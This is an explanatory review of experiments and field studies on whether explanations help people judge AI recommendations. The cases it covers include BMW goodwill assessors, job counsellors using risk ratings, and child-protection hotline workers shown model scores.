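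A real assessor who cannot tell the two groups apart might follow the system on 30 requests in each and get 52 right. An ideal assessor who also had to follow it on 60 requests would choose all 50 ordinary ones and 10 unusual ones, and get 76 right. The reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often, is 80 − 76 = 4. The discrimination loss, which comes from not telling good advice from bad, is 76 − 52 = 24. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that combining the two judgements could add to the better one alone, which is 80 − 60 = 20 here, giving losses of 0.2 and 1.2.

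If a manager saw how many wrong recommendations this assessor followed and ordered more scepticism, the results would get worse, because someone who cannot tell good advice from bad does best here by always following the system. The assessor needs help recognising the unusual requests.

The method can account for the fact that payouts are ordered, for instance by counting a miss of three steps as three times as bad as a miss of one. But the ideal decision-maker can choose only between the person's answer and the system's, while an assessor who prefers 50% and sees the system recommend 80% can also grant 60%.

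Experiments also need to give people enough information to decide well, and to judge their decisions by that information rather than by how things turned out. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice. Of these, 39 concluded that people had decided badly in some way, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. That information includes how the researchers will score answers and some evidence of how predictions relate to outcomes.

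### What explanations did in the laboratory

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight such studies and concluded that in every one the system would have done better alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time without help and 74.6% with a system that provided explanations, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. In a task like this, anything that makes people follow the system more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

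Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions like those used for American law school admission. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Participants who had help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for an answer. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

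On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. These averages don't show that, on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, accuracy on the system's mistakes rose by 5% with explanations. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to be wary.

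Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions behind this apparent over-reliance and found that people lost little by following the system too often and much more by following it on the wrong questions. In the fake-review data, people distinguished good advice from bad better when they were told how accurate the system was than when they were shown a coloured map of influential words. A sentence such as "on cars over twelve years old, the model matched assessors 70% of the time" might therefore help an assessor more than a list of contributions.

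A readable model does not by itself ensure that people follow good advice and override bad advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. The model added a fixed amount for each fact about a flat, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants could see these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. Some versions of the model used two facts and others used eight, but all versions predicted the same price for almost every flat, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked.

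In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the amounts in the two-fact version were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions on typical flats no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box. The model was more accurate than the participants on these flats, so following it more closely would have helped.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high. People who could see the amounts corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though their screens showed the figure of $350,000 per bathroom. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to American averages, gave the same result.

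Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the amounts had distracted people from the strange combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they added a message to some screens saying that the flat was unusual, which essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the amounts. This supports adding a note to the assessor's payout breakdown when the training data contain very few similar cars.

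Similar past cases are another form of explanation, and Casolin and colleagues compared them with feature attributions. They asked 274 people to name the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. After giving an answer, each participant saw the system's answer and could switch. The system was right on 7 of the 12 photographs. Depending on the group, people saw no explanation, highlighted parts of the photograph, two similar pictures from the training data, or both the highlights and the similar pictures.

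| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar pictures as examples accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only highlights, but they also accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw no explanation. In a second test, participants saw only the explanation and guessed which species the system had named. When the system was wrong, good examples made its answer easier to guess than good highlights did. The examples helped people see what the system had concluded, but didn't help them reject it when it was wrong.

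The study was exploratory and used one technique for each kind of explanation, so another way of choosing examples might work better. The pictures also had no labels, whereas past goodwill requests would come with the payouts colleagues granted.

### Are people persuaded, or is checking too much work?

One account of these results is that people find an answer more convincing when it comes with a reason, whether or not the reason is good. This fits the results for the beer reviews and the logic questions. It fits the results for the flats less well, because seeing how the model worked did not make people follow its good predictions more closely.

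*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) offers another account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people followed wrong advice. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. Mazes are a favourable test of this account because anyone can check a proposed exit by tracing the path, whereas an assessor may have to phone a dealer to check a recommended payout.

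People also have little incentive to check when somebody else bears the loss. On the labour bill in Haas's example, three steps are worth about €345. If a check has a one in ten chance of exposing a mistake of that size, it is worth about €35 to the company. The assessor gives up the time but does not keep the €35, and may have other files waiting.

The effort account can also explain why highlighted words misled people, if the highlights made the advice easier to agree with but no easier to check. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, participants could read a highlighted sentence of praise at the start of a beer review and stop before the complaint at the end. A goodwill screen that says "Complete service history" could have the same effect, because it gives the assessor a reason not to open the service record. A link to the relevant page would make the record quicker to check.

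A third possibility is that people ignore explanations. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 91 participants could click buttons to reveal the evidence for and against an answer. Of these, 57 (63%) opened both sides every time, and the rest skipped at least some of the evidence. But groups that saw evidence automatically spent about 57 seconds on each case, compared with 41 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation, so many of these people must have read at least part of it. Kornowicz also cites a 2024 experiment by Spatola in which explanatory guidance from an AI chatbot failed to improve people's results.

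Making an explanation easy to check is not enough if the person has nothing to check it against. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes this point formally by distinguishing the correct answers to a task, the model's answers, and the model's errors, which are the cases where the two differ. An explanation computed from the model contains information about the model's answers, so it can reveal an error only to someone who already knows something about the correct ones. A newcomer who reads "Low mileage supports 80%" learns how the model works, but an experienced assessor may know that this gearbox usually fails early, so low mileage should count for less than it does in the model.

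Their experiments support part of this argument. Participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers had removed the clues participants needed to use their own intuitions, and also when an explanation matched those intuitions. Prior knowledge can therefore help people recognize a bad reason, but it can also make a familiar reason persuasive. For example, an assessor who believes in rewarding regular servicing may accept "complete service history" without asking whether it justifies three extra steps.

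The account that combines effort with knowledge explains the most of the three. It predicts that explanations will help when people know the subject and can check the reason quickly, and it allows for explanations persuading people when neither is true. However, the direct evidence for it comes mainly from maze tasks, and most participants in these experiments were not experts. They also worked for small payments and did not have to answer to anyone for their decisions, so the results may not apply to assessors at work.

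### Deciding before seeing the advice

Haas and colleagues want BMW's assessors to choose a figure before they see the system's. The main reason to expect this to help is anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgements towards it. An assessor who sees 80% first may look for reasons for 80% and never consider what figure they would have chosen from the file alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps people to judge a case before they see the system's advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) review it in *Towards the New XAI* and report that, in some studies, people who judge first are less likely to accept wrong advice. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the system's prediction together with the question, and the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the system's. The two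 groups were about equally accurate.

Related designs, called cognitive forcing, push people to think before they accept an answer by making them request the advice or wait 30 seconds for it. Le and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance, but takes more time and lowers trust in the system. Kornowicz reports that in one of the main experiments, people followed wrong advice less often but performed no better overall than people who saw an ordinary explanation, presumably because they also followed good advice less often.

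To test the effect of judging first, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 1,000 people in their third experiment price all 12 flats before they knew that a model would help them. People then saw the model's predictions and revised their prices. The weight of advice was about the same for the simple readable model and the complex black box. People who could see the amounts corrected the model's mistakes better than those who could see them in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the odd flats while there was nothing else on the screen. The experiments also differed in pay and in the amount of practice, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups.

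Asking assessors to record their own figure before they see the recommendation would help a carmaker evaluate explanations, even if it does not improve decisions. For every request, the company could calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the assessor moved from the first figure towards the recommendation. It could then show explanations on a random half of the requests and see whether assessors moved further towards recommendations that a panel considered reasonable than towards those it did not. Without the first figures, it could measure only how closely the final figures agreed with the recommendations.

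### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

A more radical design leaves out the recommendation. The system presents evidence for and against each possible answer, and the person decides. The computer scientist Tim Miller, who proposed this approach and called it "evaluative AI", argues that a recommendation makes people focus on one answer too early.

Le and colleagues built such a system with a measure called the weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a fact *x*, it is:

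woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

P(*x* | *h*) is the probability of finding the fact in cases where *h* is the answer. Suppose 60% of cars that received full payment had a complete service history, compared with 30% of all other cars. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so a complete history counts in favour of full payment. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, so the fact would count against full payment.

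Le and colleagues asked 302 people to decide whether the prices of 12 American houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, without a recommendation. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them.

| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Average error in stated confidence (Brier score) |
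|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| That evidence only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for every option | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the truth, coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. Showing people evidence for every option led to much less over-reliance than giving them a recommendation. Under-reliance rose by a smaller amount, and people took no longer. Showing evidence for one unnamed option worked badly, probably because people could not tell which option it supported.

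The over-reliance figures, including the 53.3%, may partly count mistakes that people would have made without any help. Two of the groups never saw the recommendation, so Le and colleagues could measure only whether those groups' answers agreed with the model's. The study also had no group that worked without help, which would have shown how often people make the same mistakes as the model on their own.

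Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose people behaved the same way with 100 recommendations, of which 10 were wrong. With the recommendation on the screen, they would follow about 7 wrong ones and reject about 16 right ones, which makes 23 mistakes. With evidence for every option, they would agree with about 5 wrong ones and depart from about 22 right ones, which makes 27. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, showing evidence for every option is better only when more than about 24% of recommendations are wrong.

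BMW's model differs from its assessors on about 11% of requests when it sorts them into no, partial and full payment, which would favour keeping the recommendation. But if the system settled the easy requests without a person, the difference could rise to about 22% of the remaining requests, and the two designs would perform almost equally well. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably adjust their behaviour to a more reliable system.

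The evidence can also be wrong. Le and colleagues ran a smaller study in which 95 people explained their choices in writing. People who saw evidence for every option used it more than the other groups did, and several noticed when two price levels had similar support. But for one house whose true price was high, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and much of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone chose medium, so the model still influenced people when it gave no recommendation.

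Kornowicz later tested the approach, with less favourable results. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. He drew the four from a pool of 20 people, and the model was right about 15 of them. He used SHAP to sort the facts into evidence for and against a high income, and the language model GPT-4o to describe that evidence in sentences.

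| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the model itself scored 0.178. The group with the buttons, which was meant to represent Miller's approach, had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the design helps, and does not establish that it harms. Kornowicz did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, so his results do not contradict Le and colleagues on those points.

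The two experiments also differed in ways that could matter. Le and colleagues showed the evidence from the start, offered three possible answers and asked about 12 houses, while Kornowicz showed the evidence only on request, offered two possible answers and asked about four people. His model was also little better than many of the participants, since 44% of those without help scored better than it did.

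One of his findings suggests a drawback of AI help that accuracy does not measure. When he asked people how they had decided, 92% of those without help mentioned at least one fact about the strangers, compared with between 51% and 66% in the groups with AI help. Kornowicz suggests that people had handed some of the thinking to the system. An assessor who did the same would have less to say to a customer who asked for reasons.

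A goodwill system would need to adapt the design to an ordered scale, because evidence for a middle step is as hard to interpret as a SHAP contribution to its probability. Suppose a third of past requests received a payout of less than 50%, a third exactly 50% and a third more, and that 30%, 50% and 70% of the requests in these groups, respectively, had complete service histories. The share among requests that did not receive 50% is also 50%, the average of 30% and 70%. The ratio of the two shares is therefore 1 and the weight of evidence is zero, so the screen would show that the service history is irrelevant to a 50% payout.

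As with SHAP, it is better to ask whether the payout should be above a given level. Complete histories appear in 70% of requests that received more than 50% and in 40% of the rest, so a complete history is clear evidence for going above 50%. An assessor considering 50% could see the evidence for and against going higher, instead of a separate list for each of the eleven steps.

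## What happens when working assessors are given explanations?

Unlike most people in the laboratory experiments, BMW's assessors know their subject and make decisions that cost somebody money. Haas and colleagues asked them, and the people who build and check the model, which explanations they would find useful. Evidence about what professionals decide after they are given explanations comes from other fields, mainly job counselling and child protection.

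### How BMW's staff chose an explanation

Haas and colleagues started from the model BMW already had and worked through six steps. They identified everyone with a stake in the system, chose a type of explanation, designed how it would look, built it, tested it technically, and asked the staff to judge it. If the result was poor at any point, the developers would go back to an earlier step.

To choose the type of explanation, they surveyed 36 people who handled goodwill, most of the relevant staff in the national market where BMW planned to introduce the system. The respondents were 16 assessors, 12 IT specialists and 8 "model breakers", the policy specialists, auditors and managers who check the model. Each person read plain descriptions, with examples, of feature attributions, rules, typical past cases and counterfactuals, and rated on a five-point scale how well each type would meet their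 needs.

The median answer was "agree" for everything except local feature attributions, for which the IT specialists and model breakers, who build or check the model, had a median of "strongly agree". The assessors, who decide on requests, had a median of "agree" for these too, and the difference between them and the other groups was statistically significant. BMW went ahead with local attributions, but going by the medians, the assessors would have been just as happy with counterfactuals or past cases.

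Haas and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not fully understand how the methods differ, since respondents rated all of them as useful. The researchers had expected people to prefer rules, because BMW already uses fixed rules for goodwill. They guess that the existing rules, which had grown for a decade, had put people off. They had also expected the model breakers to want an overview of the whole model, but this group preferred to look at individual requests too.

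The second survey had 23 respondents: 11 assessors, 6 IT specialists and 6 model breakers. They saw four presentations of the same attributions and picked a favourite. Two were charts, one with coloured arrows showing what pushes the payout up or down from the average, and one with a line that moves from the average to the recommendation as each fact adds its share. The third was a plain list of the facts for and against. The fourth was the short text that sets those facts against the dealer's request.

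The short text won about half of the votes overall and nearly two thirds of the assessors' votes. Random choice would have given it 25%. Because there were so few voters, the margins are wide, from 31% to 69% overall and from 39% to 90% among assessors, but both ranges are entirely above 25%. Haas and colleagues had not expected the text to do so well, because unlike the charts it doesn't show how much each fact contributed. They think people without technical training find text more natural and can use it without instruction.

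### What the surveys leave open

In the second survey, the median answer was also "agree" for each of three statements: that the explanation increased respondents' trust in the system, that they would follow the recommended payout because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. Haas and colleagues conclude that all the groups trusted the system more, because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. With six people in two of the three groups, that test could have missed a large difference.

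None of this shows that the explanations improved payouts. The researchers did not measure payouts, errors, overrides or how long the work took. Agreement with the second statement is desirable only if the recommendations are right. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that more trust may lead to over-reliance.

It is also hard to tell how much of the trust came from the explanations, because nobody measured trust beforehand and there was no comparison group that used the system without explanations. Some staff had helped refine the surveys and designs in focus groups, and Haas and colleagues believe this involvement itself improved attitudes. Amarasinghe and colleagues also list involvement, training and the stability of a model's predictions as sources of trust other than explanations. BMW funded the study and employed two of its five authors.

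In the technical check, the researchers tested stability by very slightly changing some of the numbers in 100 requests, for instance by making the car a month older. The recommendation changed for at most one request in a hundred. The two most important facts stayed the same in 96% of the labour explanations and all of the parts explanations, but the top five changed in 47% for labour and 53% for parts. Haas and colleagues consider this stable enough. But the text that the staff preferred can list several facts on each side, so two customers with almost identical cars could hear different reasons, at least towards the end of the list. Limiting the text to the two strongest facts would avoid most of this.

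The faithfulness check went better. When the researchers replaced the facts in 578 requests, starting with the most important fact, the model's error rose sharply after the first replacement and then levelled off.

### Job counsellors who saw the model's reasons

An employment service, unlike a carmaker, can find out whether its assessments were right. In one European country, a counsellor must give each newly unemployed person a low, medium or high rating for the risk of still being out of work after a year.

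From October 2019 to June 2020, researchers showed counsellors in six job centres a risk rating from a model made of decision trees. In three centres, the screen also showed the six facts that SHAP ranked highest, while in the other three it gave no reasons. Counsellors could keep or override the rating, and then stated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. A "high" rating came with six facts that raised the risk, and a "low" rating with six that lowered it. Only a "medium" rating came with facts on both sides, as BMW's text does.

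Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, studied the counsellors' confidence. They first used statistics to infer which facts the counsellors themselves relied on, such as the person's age and whether they received a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases in which at least four of SHAP's six facts were on that list with cases in which none were. For the centres without explanations, they used the facts that the screen would have shown. Their regression gives these averages:

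| | None of the six facts matched | Four or more matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Rating and reasons | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, in which people become surer when a reason agrees with what they already believe. The averages suggest a slightly different interpretation, that reasons which did not match the counsellors' beliefs unsettled them more than matching reasons reassured them. Matching reasons raised confidence by only about 0.03, while the others lowered it by 0.25.

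Confirmation is easier to see in the overrides. Certain facts, including non-EU citizenship and schooling that ended at ninth grade, tended to make counsellors raise the model's rating. When counsellors raised a rating and at least two such facts were among the six, their average confidence was 3.79 with the explanation and 3.61 without it. The explanation seems to have made them surer of overrides that their beliefs already favoured. Higher confidence is not necessarily a mistake, though, and the 2022 paper did not report whether the assessments were correct.

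In a follow-up, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) obtained records of who had remained unemployed for a year. In the experiment, 79 counsellors had received explanations and 77 had not. The analysis covered 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high-risk and focused on a disagreement about education. Counsellors tended to lower the rating of people with a college education, whereas the model tended to treat a college education as a sign of higher risk.

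Final assessments were less accurate in the centres with explanations than in the others, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six facts and by about 14 points when it was. Most of the loss in accuracy came from overrides. In cases where college education was listed, or would have been if an explanation had been given, overrides were less accurate than the ratings counsellors kept. The gap was about 16 points without explanations and about 28 points with them.

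Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew attention to the one fact in dispute and away from the rest of the file. That is plausible, but they did not observe what the counsellors looked at. They also point out that the same kind of conflict could improve decisions if the person had information the model lacked. But an organisation cannot know in advance whether its staff's objections will be based on such information.

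The size of the effect is uncertain too. The researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres, and with only three in each group, some other difference between the centres could account for part of it. They followed each person for a year, much of which fell in the pandemic, when the model's training data and the counsellors' experience may both have been poor guides. The researchers identified only one conflict, college education, so the result might not hold for other facts.

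A goodwill system could easily produce a similar conflict. Suppose assessors believe that old cars deserve little, but the model has learned from a few generous payouts on well-kept ones. The explanation might then list the car's age as a reason for a higher payout. An assessor could reject the recommendation because of that line without considering the defect.

### Hotline workers who saw wrong scores

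Workers on a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to send someone to investigate a family. Since August 2016, a model has helped them by scoring each report from 1 to 20 according to the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the true values. As a result, some of the scores the workers saw were wrong, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot.

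De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether people notice bad advice. They compared the displayed score with the score the model would have given with the right inputs, for 11,802 reports on which workers had a free choice. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Workers investigated the families with the highest correct scores about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right.

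Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Inflated scores made a visible difference only at the top of the scale, where the system labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory" and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with that label and 57% of those that had it by mistake.

The workers paid at least some attention to the model. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among cases the model would correctly label as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

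This is encouraging, but "correct" here means what the model would have computed with the right inputs. The hotline workers could look up the same records in the county's database, so they may have matched the corrected score by reading them. The study shows that people can compensate for faulty data, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can spot a model that has the right data and weighs it badly. Among families with scores of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues did find that social workers who visited opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But opening a case is another professional's judgement, and the visit took place only if the hotline worker had asked for it.

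The screen did not explain the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a display of the inputs might have helped workers find the fault, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the records. Explanations of goodwill recommendations could also have either effect. If a data error marked every service history as incomplete, an assessor who had the invoices open would notice the error on reading "Gaps in the service history count against this request", but one who had not looked at them would take the sentence as a reason to pay less.

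All the hotline workers had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would read the raw records as carefully. A carmaker would face the same question once it had assessors who learned the job with a recommendation on the screen.

### A score without reasons that reduced harm

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar model in a randomised trial, which allows firmer conclusions about its effect on children. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. During the trial, chance determined whether a team could see the model's score for a family. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

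The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The teams knew what kind of information it used but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. They were free to ignore the score without penalty, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

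Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations. That change is modest and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not how to combine them.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better whom to investigate within each range of scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or high-scoring children more often. The model had data on the family's history but not on the new allegation, which the team had just heard. From the written discussion notes, Grimon and Mills infer that with the score, workers spent less effort piecing together the history and could concentrate on what had changed. Their simulations suggest that following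 the score automatically would have done worse than letting the teams decide, although no group in the trial worked that way.

The trial shows that professionals can benefit from a model whose individual outputs they cannot explain, provided they know what it covers and what it leaves out. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, because nobody received any. BMW could divide the work much as the trial did, and a permanent on-screen note that the model does not use the dealer's comments might help as much as a new list of reasons for every request.

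Other evaluations of such tools are less conclusive. Grimon and Mills describe a trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in another child protection agency. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in how often teams investigated, but it was disrupted by the pandemic and too weak to detect effects on the children.

### How working conditions change the picture

Amarasinghe and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly tested explanation methods on standard datasets and on participants such as paid online workers. Professionals differ from such participants in several ways, not all of which favour the professionals.

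The most obvious difference between working assessors and laboratory participants is that the assessors know things the model does not. In the laboratory, people usually saw much the same facts as the model. The hotline workers had heard the call and could search the records, and the Colorado teams had the allegation, so both could check the score against other information. The job counsellors had usually met the person face to face, yet their overrides were less accurate than the ratings they left unchanged. Experience can also give assessors mistaken beliefs, such as one about graduates.

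Professionals also have less time than an experiment usually allows. *Sibyl* (2021), a usability study of such models, describes teams in a Colorado county that discussed a report for one to two minutes before making a decision. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that people rely more on automated advice when they are under time pressure or their tasks are complex. An assessor with a queue of files may read only the first fact in an explanation, so it is important that this fact is the right one.

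The counsellors also never learned whether their assessments had been accurate, so nothing corrected their view of graduates. Wan and colleagues recommended in 2022 that organisations regularly show decision-makers cases together with their outcomes. A carmaker has no outcomes to show, but it could show assessors what several colleagues would have granted on the same file. Assessors could then see when their opinion was unusual, but not whether the majority was right.

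It is not obvious whether assessors are more likely to follow the system too much or too little. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have observed over-reliance mainly in tasks with a right answer that a person could find, such as diagnosing a cockpit fault, and under-reliance mainly in forecasting, where people lose faith in a system after seeing it make mistakes. Goodwill assessments fit neither pattern, because an assessor's only sign that the system is wrong is that its figure differs from their own, and the assessor may be the one who is wrong.

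Finally, professionals are accountable to others, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that such accountability reduces automation bias. But the effect may depend on which decisions people have to defend. Having to defend every decision gives them a reason to examine the file, whereas having to defend only their overrides gives them a reason to agree with the system.

### Recording and reviewing overrides

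The county's rule for "mandatory" cases made high scores harder to override, because a worker needed approval to close a case with a high score. Closing a case whose score was wrongly low required no approval. This may be sensible for child protection, where missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Workers and supervisors still overrode the "mandatory" label and closed about a third of the cases that had it.

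A similar rule for goodwill could change the policy without anyone deciding to. Suppose an assessor needs approval to pay more than the recommendation, but not to pay less. Suppose also that, out of 100 requests, the model recommends 30 percentage points more than a panel of assessors would grant on 10, and 30 points less on another 10. If assessors correct all the high figures but only half of the low ones, five customers still get 30 points too little. The average payout is then 1.5 points below what the panel would have granted, although the model's errors cancelled out.

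In Colorado, the teams had to reach a unanimous decision, and they recorded their reasoning in a shared document as they talked, including the main facts about the family and the next steps. Since the teams wrote these notes during the discussion, researchers could later use them to see how the score had changed what people talked about. The notes were less reliable on whether a team had looked at the score, because a team that didn't mention it might have ignored it or forgotten to write it down. Software that logs when somebody opens a recommendation or an explanation would remove this doubt. BMW's design would make such logging fairly easy, since the explanations are in a separate web application.

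The employment service stored the model's rating, the counsellor's final rating and the counsellor's confidence, so Wan and colleagues could analyse the overrides together and work out which facts went with raising or lowering the model's rating. They found that counsellors tended to raise the risk rating of people from outside the EU. This could reflect real obstacles in the job market or prejudice, and a manager who reviewed overrides one at a time would probably have missed the pattern. Wan and colleagues therefore want audits to cover people's decisions as well as the algorithm. BMW's auditors could run the same analysis to see whether assessors tend to cut the recommendation for certain dealers or models.

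Haas and colleagues propose that BMW monitor whether assessors drift towards always accepting or always rejecting the system's recommendations. This would catch the extremes, but reviewers would also need to read a sample of the requests where the assessor agreed with the system. If they read only the overrides, they will never see a request where the assessor and the system made the same mistake.
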